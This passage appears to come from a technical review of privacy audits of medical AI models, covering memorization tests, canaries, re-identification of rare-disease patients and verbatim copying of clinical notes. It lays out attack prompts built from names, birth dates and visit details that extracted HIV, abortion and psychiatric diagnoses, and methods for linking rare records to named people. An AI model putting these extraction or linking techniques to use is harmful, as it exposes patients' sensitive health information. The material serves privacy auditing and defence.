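Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the texts, so about 100 models had trained on any given text and 300 had not. The same 400 models can be used to test every text, which takes far less computation than training a new model with each record removed. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) removed passages one at a time in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, and needed 50 extra models to check 50 passages.

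Whether 400 models is too many to train depends on the model. Fallahpour and colleagues report that one pass through the first EHRMamba's training data took 14 and a half minutes, apparently on four high-end graphics processors. Fifteen passes take about 3.6 hours, and should take a quarter of that time on a quarter of the data. Training all 400 models would then take about 15 days on the same hardware, which many university groups could manage. It would take more than a year for a model with a four-day training run, like the one Stibbe and colleagues trained on MIMIC-IV. Almost no one could do it for Epic's largest Comet model.

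Models trained on a quarter of the patients may also memorize more than the full model does. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found more memorization in models adapted to smaller datasets.

They also propose a version that takes much less computation because it needs only two models. The auditor splits the patients randomly in half, trains one model on each half, and compares the probabilities the two models give to the same code in the same record. If the model trained on the patient gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.30 and the other gives it 0.06, the score is ln(0.30/0.06), or about 1.6. If both give 0.30, the score is zero. With only one comparison model, some of the difference for any one patient will be due to chance, so the method is better at measuring memorization across many patients than at showing that a model memorized a particular one.

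Tiwari and colleagues avoid retraining. They divide the probability of an output after its own prompt by its average probability after many other prompts drawn from the training data. In their example, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is common. If "John Doe" is also likely after many other prompts, its appearance here is weak evidence that the model memorized this passage. In a small trial, the correlation between this ratio and the with-and-without measure was 0.71. For the largest Llama and OPT language models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages counted as memorized under an older definition were statistically common.

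This is similar to T5 but more thorough, since it replaces the whole prompt instead of one detail. It would filter out routine blood tests well, but it would not settle the hard medical cases. A patient whose prompt mentions lithium is far more likely than other patients to have bipolar disorder, so the ratio would be high even if the model had memorized nobody. The auditor would still need to know what a model trained without that patient's record would have predicted.

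### Comparing with held-out patients

An auditor who needs only an average does not need a second model. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that, averaged over all training records, the difference between their two models should equal the gap between one model's performance on its training data and on new data. An auditor can keep some patients out of training, run the same test on both groups, and attribute any excess among the training patients to memorization. The two groups must be alike, and a random split ensures this if they are large enough. Matching individual patients, as Ronaghi and colleagues did, is stricter.

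The MIT group didn't report this comparison for T2, although it used a separate test group in T3 and T4. The first EHRMamba's test group was large enough to make the comparison informative. Of its 24,924 patients, about 1,500 would have a sensitive mental health diagnosis at the rate seen in T2. With 50-code prompts, the model identified 11.4% of the patients with such a diagnosis in T2. If it also identified about 11% of the 1,500, its success in T2 would be ordinary prediction. With groups of this size, a difference of more than about 2 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

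The released code should make this comparison easy to add, if the group can still tell which patients EHRMamba2 trained on. But the comparison is an average, so it could hide a few badly exposed patients like those Knolle and colleagues found.

### The Imperial College audit

Stibbe and colleagues at Imperial College London built their audit around this comparison. They trained a transformer with 49.5 million parameters on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and held out the records of others. They tested the model at three stages: early in training, at the point when it best predicted the held-out records, and at the end of their four-day computing budget.

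In the reconstruction test, the model continued the records of 3,000 training and 3,000 held-out patients from token 401 to token 500. More context improved its accuracy for both groups. At the two later stages, with 320 to 400 tokens of context, accuracy was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients than for held-out patients, or less than one extra correct token per 100.

Almost all the accuracy therefore came from general patterns. But the small average gap could also come from memorizing a few patients' records. For example, if the model normally gets 30% of the tokens right, the gap would still be about 0.65 points if it rebuilt the stretch perfectly for 28 of the 3,000 training patients and did nothing unusual for the rest. The test also left out more than half of all patients, because it required at least 500 tokens and the median record had 337.

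The depression test described earlier found no excess disclosure for training patients at any stage. The differences from held-out patients were +0.58, −0.47 and −1.45 percentage points, all within the range of chance. At the middle stage, the data do not rule out an excess of up to 1.6 points.

The prompts were short and depression often appears late in the record, which limits how much leakage the test could detect, but not by enough to hide widespread memorization. In about 66% of the training patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared within 1,000 tokens, so a model with perfect recall would have produced it in at least 66% of continuations, while the actual model did so in about 16%.

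### Canaries

Held-out comparisons still have to detect a small number of correct guesses that come from memorization among the many that come from medical knowledge. Auditors can avoid this problem by adding a canary, a random label, to a training record. Medical knowledge can't predict the label, so a model can recover it only by memorizing it.

Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model on the same patients, but first added a label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. They assigned the labels at random, half of each. After training, they gave the model each record without its label and compared the scores it gave to A and B. The memorization score for a patient is

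$$\mu = 2\,\sigma(z_{\text{own}} - z_{\text{other}}) - 1, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $z_{\text{own}}$ is the model's raw score for the patient's own label and $z_{\text{other}}$ its score for the other one. Suppose a patient has label A, and the model gives A a raw score of 1.3 and B a raw score of 1.0. The difference of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.574 for A, so $\mu$ is about 0.15. If the patient's label had been B, $\mu$ would be −0.15. A score of 1 means certainty about the right label and 0 means no preference.

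For a model that has memorized nothing, positive and negative scores should balance. These are the results:

| Model | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, held-out patients | Average $\mu$, training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, early | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.002 |
| Full data, best | 0.549 | 0.500 | 0.008 |
| Full data, end | 0.548 | 0.498 | 0.008 |
| Overfit on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.969 |

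The 0.549 shows a small but real effect, since its margin of error is only about 0.002 with so many patients. The model had retained something about its training patients beyond what medical knowledge would account for.

The individual scores show that the leakage was small. At the best stage, 30,529 training patients had a score above 0.1 and 22,311 had one below −0.1. An attacker who guessed only for these patients, always choosing the label the model favored, would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of all 228,508 patients, only one had a score above 0.5 and one had a score below −0.5. The scores therefore show no group of badly exposed patients for this kind of label in the full-scale model.

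#### The positive control

The overfit model shows that the canary test works when memorization is strong. Without such a check, a result near 0.5 could just mean that the method was broken, as may have happened with the probes in T3.

The contrast also suggests that the full-scale model memorized so little because it had few parameters per patient, about 217 compared with 49,500 in the overfit model. Judging by the batch sizes, both models went through their patients' records hundreds of times. The first EHRMamba made only 15 passes over its training data, so its average memorization is probably weak too, though it has a different design and nobody has planted canaries in it.

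There is little evidence between these extremes. Memorization is easy to detect in a model that has memorized all 1,000 of its training patients, but an auditor of a real model is more likely to face a few dozen memorized patients among hundreds of thousands. Researchers could test this case by repeating some patients' records many times within the full training set and checking whether the reconstruction and depression tests detect the memorization.

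#### From a random label to a diagnosis

Stibbe and colleagues caution that the canary result doesn't directly measure memorization in the original model, because the canary labels were in a separate one. The two models had nearly the same losses, though, and similar scores on five prediction tasks, such as death in hospital, with average AUROCs of 0.817 and 0.815. They also caution that recovering an arbitrary label does not show that anyone could extract a medical event.

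Real diagnoses could be easier or harder to memorize than the labels. A hospital may record a chronic illness at every visit, which gives the model many chances to memorize it, whereas each label appeared only once. But memorizing a diagnosis does little to improve a model's predictions if the model can work it out from the rest of the record.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues demonstrated this second effect with invented job applications. Each applicant had a number determined by an unstated rule from details in the application. When the rule was simple, the model learned it within a few passes over the training data and memorized almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorized individual applicants' numbers instead. By analogy, a model is most likely to memorize diagnoses that the rest of the record does not predict, and a correct output for one of these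 is also the most suggestive of memorization.

### Auditing generators of synthetic records

Hospitals also use models of this kind to produce synthetic records. Stibbe and colleagues argue in their position paper that developers should run the same patient-level tests on these generators, including reconstruction and canary tests, before releasing any data.

Their main evidence is a comparison of four well-known generators. All four had undergone membership inference tests, but the tests had little in common:

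| Generator | How the test picked out supposed training patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PromptEHR | A classifier scored how predictable each record was to a second model | AUROC 0.505 |
| HALO | The half of the records closest to the synthetic data | Accuracy 0.501 and 0.492 |
| CEHR-GPT | Records within a fixed distance of a synthetic one, ignoring the order of events | Accuracy 0.4997 |
| RawMed | Records within a threshold distance, compared position by position | Accuracy 0.498 and 0.497 |

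All the results are close to guessing, but that doesn't necessarily mean they agree, because a weak test also gives a result close to guessing. In the CEHR-GPT test, the allowed distance was 5, and a difference in sex and race alone added 4. Only 7% of records fell within the limit. A test like that could easily miss a patient whose medical history the generator had copied.

The case for better tests is convincing, but the proposed tests measure a different risk from the one many hospitals face. If a hospital publishes only synthetic records and keeps the generator private, no outsider can prompt it with the first 400 tokens of a patient's history. A generator could fail the reconstruction test and still never produce that patient's record unprompted. The tests are most relevant when a developer releases the generator. Otherwise, they are a cautious check on what it has stored.

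Zhumagambetov and colleagues, whose attacks on published synthetic data mostly failed, also consider privacy audits essential, even when a developer uses other protections. HALO was among the generators they attacked. Stibbe and colleagues accept that an audit cannot make synthetic data legally anonymous or safe to release, but say it gives better evidence to the people who make those decisions. A developer also has to add canaries before training. For models already in use, Stibbe and colleagues call for tests that can detect patient-specific memorization without retraining.

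## Testing patients with rare conditions and other small groups

T6, the sub-population test, checks for leaks that affect only a small group of patients and would not show up in an average over all patients. MIT News reported that patients with unique conditions are especially vulnerable because they are easy to pick out, and that they may need more protection than others. This risk comes from linking, because an unusual record is easier to match to a named person even if no model trained on it. Separately, models may memorize unusual records more strongly than ordinary ones, and a patient could face either risk without the other.

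### Linking a rare record to a person

A de-identified record has no name, so an attacker has to recognise the patient from its contents. Diagnosis codes are enough if the attacker knows all of them. Loukides, Denny and Malin (2010), in *The disclosure of diagnosis codes can breach research participants' privacy*, found that about 96% of the hospital patients they studied had a set of codes that nobody else in a population of 1.2 million shared. *Re-identification potential of structured health data*, a German review, notes that combinations of drugs or procedures can be unique too. But an attacker who already has a patient's full list of diagnoses can learn little more from a model.

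A single rare code is a more realistic starting point. *An Analysis of Erlangen University Hospital's Billing Data* (Kampf, Kraska and Prokosch, 2019) examined the records of 423,087 patients. It counted 3,351 of the 12,652 different diagnosis codes (26.5%) as unique to one patient. That count is probably too high, because it treated main and secondary diagnoses separately. A code that one patient had as a main diagnosis and 50 had as a secondary one would still be counted as unique.

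The count also depends on how detailed the codes are. When Kampf and colleagues kept only the first three characters of each code, the number of unique cases fell from 3,351 to 97. Adding sex and exact age to the full codes gave 287,733 combinations that each matched only one patient, but using three-character codes and ten-year age bands reduced that number to 5,835. A patient with a unique code may therefore have a fairly ordinary illness that someone coded in unusual detail.

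An attacker also needs a name to link to a unique combination of details. Gow, Moffatt and Blackport (2020), in *Participation in patient support forums may put rare disease patient data at risk*, searched support forums, social media and public records for the names and other personal details of 80 patients with eight rare diseases. They estimated how many people in the United States shared each patient's disease, age, sex, marital status and three-digit postcode area. For 59 of the 80, the estimate was fewer than five people, and 46 were probably the only such person in the country. None of ten patients with multiple sclerosis, which is far more common, was at high risk.

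Gow and colleagues did not try to find patients with rare conditions in real hospital data, since that would have breached their privacy. They were concerned that someone who writes openly about having thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, could unwittingly reveal an HIV diagnosis in the same health record.

Others have made such matches. *Risks to Patient Privacy* describes an attempt to match names in local news stories to Maine hospital data. Of 244 names, 69 matched exactly one hospitalization. In March 2026, The Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally posted online de-identified data from UK Biobank, a research database with 500,000 volunteers. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a reporter found one consenting volunteer's hospital diagnoses using only the person's birth month and year and details of a major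 operation. UK Biobank replied that this requires specific matching information from another source. It does, but many relatives and colleagues have such information. MIMIC-IV's shifted dates would make the same search harder.

Reports of real harm are scarce. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022) describes a study that found no reported re-identification of patients through public health data between 2016 and 2021. The hospital has an interest in this result because it is the source of MIMIC-IV. An attacker is also unlikely to report a success. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) found so few published attempts to re-identify patient data that its literature review had to include other kinds of data. There may be few reported cases partly because few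 people have tried.

### T6: prompting with a rare code

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested patients with rare conditions as follows:

1. Find patients with a diagnosis or procedure code that appears only once in the training data.
2. Prompt the model with the patient's age and that code.
3. Generate continuations and measure how likely a sensitive diagnosis is to appear, as in T2.
4. Treat a low score as a sign that rarity alone does not expose the patient, and investigate any high score.

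A prompt giving a patient's age and rare disease is closer to what a real attacker might know than one giving the first ten codes of a hospital record. Anyone who reads a support forum could learn a patient's age and disease.

The group describes two cases as concerning. One involved dependence on sedatives, hypnotics or anxiolytics, which are mostly sleeping pills and anti-anxiety drugs, and the other involved a mild manic episode without psychotic symptoms. The paper isn't entirely clear about whether the codes for these conditions were in the prompts or in the model's output. The prompts seem more likely, because the group says the codes strongly indicate the sensitive attribute being tested.

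If so, the attacker's prompt already contained most of the answer. Someone who knows that a patient is dependent on sedatives learns little when the model predicts substance abuse. T2 was supposed to prevent this by deleting codes directly related to the sensitive diagnosis. The audit lists "manic episodes" as a sensitive mental health condition, so the rule would have left only the patient's age in the prompt. The list of substances omits sedatives, which may be why the sedative code was not deleted.

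The model may also have just repeated a diagnosis from the prompt. Hospitals often record a chronic condition at each visit, so a model can learn from all its patients that a diagnosis tends to recur. If EHRMamba2 repeated the manic episode for this reason, T6 would count the repeat as a disclosure. But recalling the patient's real record would not produce a repeat, because a code that appears only once in the training data appears only once in that record. As reported, the two cases are therefore weak evidence that the model recalled anyone.

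It would be more worrying if the rare code had led the model to a different diagnosis, for instance from sedative dependence to alcohol dependence. A doctor would find that link unremarkable, but the model can learn what a code means only from its training records. If the code is a single token and only one patient had it, the model must have learned the link from that patient, whereas if codes are split into several tokens, it could have learned the link from patients with related codes. An auditor could check for this by excluding the prompt's own code from the count and listing the other diagnoses that appear.

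### Patients over 85

Tonekaboni and colleagues also examined patients over 85, who make up about 5% of MIMIC-IV. They expected a model to be more likely to overfit this small group, and argued that any leak would be more serious because these patients are easier to identify. Knowing that a patient is over 85 reduces the number of possible matches, but doesn't identify anyone by itself, since 5% of the dataset is still thousands of people.

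In the T2 results for the oldest patients, the auditors flagged nobody in any category at any prompt length. AUROC ranged from 0.465 to 0.566. With 50 codes, it was 0.49 for infectious disease, 0.465 for substance abuse and 0.565 for mental health, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for patients of all ages. If the model had widely memorized the oldest patients' diagnoses, its AUROC should have been higher for them than for other patients.

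However, very few patients over 85 had these diagnoses. If about 5% of the roughly 29,000 patients in T2 were over 85, the reported rates at 50 codes imply that about eight had a substance abuse diagnosis, 18 an infectious disease and 22 a mental health diagnosis. At T2's recall for all patients, the auditors would have expected only three or four correct flags in total. The 30% threshold is also very high for conditions that affect about 1% of a group.

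Some of the table's figures also look wrong. The share of over-85s with a substance abuse diagnosis is 5.7% in the row for age-only prompts but about 0.6% in the other three rows, although prompt length should barely affect who is in the group. The share with an infectious disease varies from 1.1% to 4.8%, and 4.8% is also the figure for patients of all ages.

Neither part of T6 shows that EHRMamba2 memorized unusual patients more than others. The statement in MIT News is reasonable as a warning about linking, which is also the reason the article gives, but it is not an experimental finding.

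### Does a model memorize rare patients more strongly?

There are good reasons to expect a higher risk of leakage for patients with rare conditions and those in other small groups. A model may be able to predict a rare event only by storing it, and Knolle and colleagues found disproportionate risk among patients from small groups. But newer work suggests that rarity alone is a poor guide to which patients are exposed.

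In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues (2026) tested medical image models that developers adapt to private patient data. They trained otherwise identical models with and without a particular image and measured how much including it lowered the error on that image. They found memorization in every combination of model and dataset, but the rarest class of image was not the most memorized.

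Memorization also depended on how much an image stood out. When the researchers turned images grey in a dataset where all classes were equally common, the images' memorization score rose from 0.004 to 0.480. In another experiment, they turned images grey in two classes of similar rarity, and memorization rose in one and fell in the other. A plausible explanation is that removing colour can make an image stand out from its neighbours or blend in with them, depending on what the neighbours look like.

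Work on image generators fits this only partly. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that models memorized trucks and cars more often than aeroplanes and ships, because pictures of trucks and cars varied more and so had fewer close matches in the training data. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), which used artificial data, found that models took longer to memorize their training examples when the data included rare classes. None of these studies used coded health records, so they can't establish which patients EHRMamba2 would memorize most.

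#### The chest X-ray study

An image model's embeddings often reveal a patient's sex, age or race. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested whether the patients whose demographics are easiest to read from the embeddings are also the easiest to recognise as training patients.

They took 15,000 patients from each of two public X-ray collections and turned the images into embeddings with existing models. For each setup, they trained 200 small classifiers on these embeddings, each on a random half of 10,500 patients. Every patient was therefore in the training data of 100 classifiers and absent from the other 100. This allowed a likelihood-ratio attack on each patient, like the one in the *Nature* study.

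In the first collection, how easily a patient's demographics could be read was almost unrelated to how exposed the patient was, with all 72 correlations between −0.035 and 0.035. The second collection had a few larger correlations for age, but these were negative, so patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less exposed. Removing most of the demographic information that a simple classifier could read from the embeddings didn't reduce leakage. For the leakiest setup, the attack's AUROC was 0.907 before the removal and 0.913 after.

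The training method mattered far more. With the same embeddings, the attack had an AUROC of 0.694 against a simple linear classifier and 0.907 against a larger network trained for 30 passes. The larger network was no better at diagnosis. The attack's patient-level AUROC was at least 0.9 for about 60% of patients with the larger network, compared with 1.4% with the linear classifier. These shares are probably too high because the training sets overlap, a problem Jälkö and colleagues warn about. Their correction would lower a patient's AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.82. But the larger network leaked no more than the linear classifier when it trained for only five passes, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

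The most exposed patients tended to have more abnormal findings, rarer findings, or X-rays unlike anyone else's. After Askari and Golnari corrected for the number of X-rays per patient, these and the other features in the analysis explained at most 30% of the variation in exposure between patients. An auditor who checked only patients with rare findings would miss many of those at risk.

These results don't contradict the *Nature* study. Askari and Golnari measured how clearly a model represents a patient's demographics, whereas Knolle and colleagues looked at which groups the most exposed patients belonged to. A patient from a small group can be more exposed even if the model represents that patient's race or sex no more clearly than anyone else's.

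T6 selects patients by a single rare code, so it would miss someone whose codes are all common but whose overall history is unlike any other. An auditor could also select patients whose embeddings are furthest from their nearest neighbours, which takes little extra work if the model already produces embeddings.

### Groups too small for statistics

If an auditor tests eight patients and flags none, the true share of patients in the group who would be flagged could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. One patient is too few to estimate a rate for the group, but the auditor can measure the model's behaviour on that patient more precisely by generating more continuations. With 10,000 continuations, a measured rate of 30% for that patient is accurate to within about one percentage point.

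A patient with a unique code is hard to test because no held-out patient has the same code for comparison. An auditor can solve this by training some models with the patient's records and others without them. Training 64 models, each on a random half of the patients, would take about five days at the first EHRMamba's training speed. An auditor who can't retrain the model could pool all the patients with unique codes and compare those in the training data with those held out. That would show whether these patients' data leaks more on average, but not whose data leaks.

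Patients with more X-rays looked much more exposed when Askari and Golnari scored each patient by the worst image, but the effect mostly disappeared when they used the average or one random image. Similarly, an auditor who tries many prompts per patient and keeps the worst result would make patients with long records look more exposed, so every patient should get the same number of prompts.

It also helps to define a small group in advance. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, treats emergency patients as re-identifiable if the details an attacker has extracted match ten or fewer people. It borrows this limit from the US Medicare agency, which suppresses published counts below 11. An auditor could apply the same limit to prompts by having a clinician review every sensitive diagnosis the model generates from a prompt that matches ten or fewer patients. The limit should also apply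 to the published audit, because a table listing one patient with a named rare disease and HIV would itself leak patient information.

If the auditor can't test a rare code properly, the developer can remove it before training. The *De-Identification Handbook* from IHE, a health-technology standards group, calls this local suppression. Gow and colleagues suggest merging risky codes with those for similar diseases, which keeps more of the medical information. The model loses little either way, since it could hardly learn a general pattern from one patient. But neither method protects a patient who stands out only because of an unusual combination of common codes.

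## Auditing models trained on doctors' notes

EHRMamba2 and the Imperial College model process only codes, but doctors record much of what they know about a patient in written notes. A doctor might write that a patient started drinking after a divorce, or that her daughter answered the doctor's questions for her. Developers usually build models for such notes by training a general language model further on a large collection of them. Audits of these models have found much more copying than audits of models trained on codes.

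### How notes differ from codes

Notes often contain the names of the patient, the doctor and the clinic. If these stay in the training data, an attacker can ask about a patient by name instead of describing them through codes that other patients may share. Names are also harder to remove from notes, where software has to find each one, than from a table of codes, where it can delete the column of names.

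A doctor can word the same fact in many ways, so a model is unlikely to reproduce a long sentence by chance unless the wording is standard.

Notes also repeat themselves. Doctors often start a new note by copying an old one, as in this invented example:

> 3 March: 52-year-old teacher with well-controlled HIV, here for knee pain.
>
> 9 June: 52-year-old teacher with well-controlled HIV, here for a flu vaccine.

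Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured duplicated text in 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a hospital group in Philadelphia. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. Overall, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33% for notes written in 2015 to 54% for those written in 2020. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, found the same trend in outpatient notes at another academic medical center, where the median note in 2018 shared 58.8% of its text with the patient's previous one.

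Other text comes from templates, standard passages that the software inserts, such as a list of symptoms the patient doesn't have. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) traced the source of every character in notes from one intensive care unit. Trainee doctors had copied half of their text, taken a third from templates, and typed or dictated only 16%. The group also checked some notes by hand and found at least one error in the copied text of 86% of them. A model that memorizes such notes may therefore disclose false or outdated information about a patient.

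Copying matters for privacy because models memorize repeated text more readily, an effect that *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) confirms with canaries. In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a slightly altered copy contributed up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one, so the two invented sentences about the teacher would reinforce each other. Templates, however, recur across thousands of patients, so a model that reproduces one may reveal nothing about any of them.

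*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021), an early study, found little leakage from notes. The researchers put invented names back into de-identified hospital notes and trained BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, on them. Their simple tests linked patients to conditions no better than ranking conditions by how common they were.

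### The Stanford and MIT audit

Tonekaboni, Ghassemi and Lena Stempfle, who also worked on the EHRMamba2 audit, later worked with researchers at Stanford to audit a newer kind of model. In the study, published in June 2026, Ronaghi and colleagues further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available language model with nine billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients. The notes came from 192 small family practices in 44 US states and contained about a billion tokens, or 37,000 per patient. The researchers left names and other identifiers in the notes. Every patient had at least one of the audit's six sensitive diagnoses, such as abortion or HIV.

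The audit has its own version of the prompt ladder for coded records, with six tiers based on what particular people might know:

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Average AUROC for the six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 |
| The same, plus name | An acquaintance | 0.57 |
| The same, plus some of the patient's medications | A pharmacist, carer or relative | 0.59 |
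| Name, date of birth, date of latest visit, doctor and practice | Billing staff, a household member, anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 |
| The same, plus the reason for the visit | Someone with a leaked piece of the note | 0.72 |
| The same, plus the doctor's account of the current illness | Someone with a larger piece | 0.71 |

For each patient and tier, the model generated up to 1,000 tokens of a note, always choosing the most probable next token. Ronaghi and colleagues then checked the output for copied text and sensitive diagnoses.

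### How much text the model copied

The researchers counted text as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in the patient's own notes in the training data. Copied text made up 4.8% of the average output when the attacker knew only public facts, and 85.6% at the top tier of attacker knowledge.

The largest increase came with the appointment details. At that tier, 95.9% of outputs contained at least one copied run of text. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes, so the details of one appointment also led the model to reproduce text from other visits.

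The extra facts may not account for the whole increase. In the three lower tiers, the prompt describes the patient, while in the upper three it resembles the beginning of a note from the training data. The familiar format may have helped the model recall the text, and the audit does not test the facts and the format separately. The date in the prompt was also the date of the patient's latest note, so a relative who knows only about some other visit might get less from the model.

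#### Why much of the copied text was harmless

With the appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were template text. Ronaghi and colleagues identified this text using search rules for features such as section headings, "see above" references and lists of absent symptoms. They checked 200 passages by hand and found that the rules had correctly classified all 100 template passages and 94 of the 100 others.

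Most of the template text came from the review of systems, where the doctor asks about symptoms throughout the body. This section had the largest share of copied tokens, and about 87.5% of them were template text. A line stating that the patient has no chest pain, cough or shortness of breath can easily be 30 tokens long and may be identical in thousands of charts. The medical history and the account of the current illness were mostly specific to the patient.

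The figure of 95.9% therefore overstates the harm. A model could match some of these lines from the template alone, even for a patient whose notes were not in its training data. Running the same copying test on such patients would show how often this happens, but the published figures cover only patients in the training data.

Ronaghi and colleagues also found that 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. They treat this as a further reason to discount exact matches, which is only partly right. One shared passage they cite is a standard phrase for a single episode of major depression. The phrase doesn't identify anyone by itself, but if the model produces it in response to a patient's name and date of birth, it discloses that patient's diagnosis.

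### Which diagnoses the model disclosed

For the second check, the researchers used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether each output attributed the diagnosis to the patient. GPT-5 gave too many positive verdicts. In a sample of 300 outputs, a human reader disagreed with 19 of its 51 positive verdicts, mostly ones based on symptoms alone. A reviewer then checked all 1,084 positive verdicts of that kind and reversed 890. The results use the corrected verdicts.

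These results are for training patients when the attacker had the appointment details. The last two columns contain the whole numbers that fit the paper's published AUROCs, precision and group sizes, but these numbers are not in the paper itself.

| Diagnosis | AUROC | Patients who had it, out of 200 | Correctly disclosed (inferred) | Wrongly attributed (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.91 | 101 | 58 | 1 |
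| HIV | 0.82 | 91 | 31 | 0 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.78 | 97 | 34 | 0 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.68 | 86 | 18 | 6 |
| Anxiety | 0.67 | 105 | 37 | 12 |
| Depression | 0.58 | 94 | 22 | 11 |

The AUROCs cover only outputs that mention the diagnosis, including those that deny it. There were 76 such outputs out of 200 for abortion and 62 for HIV. If the remaining outputs are counted as a "no", the AUROCs fall to about 0.78 for abortion and 0.67 for HIV.

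The model's outputs attributed HIV to about a third of the patients who had it and to no one who didn't. An attacker could therefore be fairly confident in a positive answer, but a negative answer or no answer would mean little. The model generated only one output per patient at each tier, so an attacker who sampled many might learn more.

Giving the model more of the note did not elicit more diagnoses. In the top two tiers, the model copied more text, but the average AUROC fell slightly. Copying text and disclosing patient information are different risks, so counting matching tokens is a poor substitute for checking what the text reveals.

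#### The training-attributable gap

Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same prompts on matched patients outside the training data to find out how much of the model's success came from training on the patients' notes. For every diagnosis, each group had 100 patients with it and 100 without.

With the appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.739 for patients in the training data and about 0.516 for the others, which is hardly better than guessing. Nearly all of the model's success at this tier therefore came from having trained on the patients' own notes. The gap between the two groups was 0.223 at this tier but only 0 to 0.024 in the three lower tiers, so the little the model got right there probably came from ordinary inference.

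HIV had the largest gap, at 0.32. It was also the worst-matched diagnosis, because the proportions of men and women with HIV differed noticeably between the training group and the outside group. This mismatch probably matters little, since patients with and without HIV were closely matched by sex within each group, so the model could not have used sex to distinguish them.

This is much stronger evidence of memorization than anything in the EHRMamba2 audit.

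### What limits the result

The prompts that worked relied on names, birth dates and visit dates, which de-identification is supposed to remove. The audit therefore can't show how much the same model would leak if it were trained on de-identified notes. Ronaghi and colleagues expect it would probably leak less, but they point out that software misses some identifiers in free text and that a patient's job, family and medical history can still identify them.

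The choice of patients also affects the results. The researchers trained the model on people with sensitive diagnoses to study the patients a leak could harm most. They then tested it on groups in which about half the patients had the diagnosis, which raises precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. In the full training data, 7.7% of patients had a record of an abortion. At that rate, precision for abortion would be about 83%, compared with 98% in the test.

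The audited model also lacked the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot and teaches it to refuse some requests. Such training might suppress the copying, but Ronaghi and colleagues note that it could also make the model more likely to answer questions about a patient.

Finally, the model had trained for too long by the usual standard. Its average penalty on notes from held-out patients was lowest after the first pass through the data, at 0.409, and rose to 0.447 after the third, while its penalty on the training notes fell from 0.192 to 0.112. The audit reports results only for the version from the third pass. A developer choosing the version that best predicted new notes would have used the one from the first pass, which might leak less.

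### The Yale study

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can copy notes even when developers stop training at the best point. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Its main experiment with patient data used records from Yale New Haven Health, a Connecticut hospital system, for patients admitted after coming to the emergency department between 2014 and 2024.

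The researchers used 10,000 of these records to train Llama 3, a general model from Meta, and a medical version of it. Both models have eight billion parameters. Each learned to list the diagnoses from the doctor's account of the illness and the laboratory results. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3's first guess at the diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%.

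To measure copying, Li and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a training record and looked for a run of 30 matching tokens in what it wrote next:

| Model | 50 tokens given | 200 tokens given | 500 tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 0.0% | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 after training | 2.3% | 17.3% | 28.2% |
| Medical version before training | 0.0% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Medical version after training | 4.6% | 22.3% | 30.5% |

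Before training on these records, the models scored 7% to 9%, so a matching line does not always mean that a model has leaked patient data. Given 500 tokens of a repetitive document, they could often produce a matching line anyway. Training raised the scores by about 21 percentage points, but some of that increase may also be harmless, because the models learned Yale's templates as well as details about its patients. Testing the trained models on Yale patients whose records were not used in training would separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues compared them only with the same models before training.

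#### Names, dates and other personal details

The researchers had not de-identified the records, so they could count how many identifiers leaked. In 10,000 outputs from the trained Llama 3, they found 3,192 identifiers that matched the source record. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations.

The count of 3,192 includes doctors' names, and one output can contain several identifiers, so the figure isn't the number of patients exposed. A model can also guess an age or repeat a date from the prompt, and there is no comparison with patients outside the training data to show how often that happened.

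Li and colleagues then read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the source records. They found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, although 23 of those were only the patient's sex. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including 19 mentions of alcohol or drug use and 34 details about relatives, such as a daughter who had supplied the medical history. Ordinary de-identification is not designed to remove most of these details. The researchers had picked outputs that resembled the records, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often such information appears in a typical output.

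#### When the copying started

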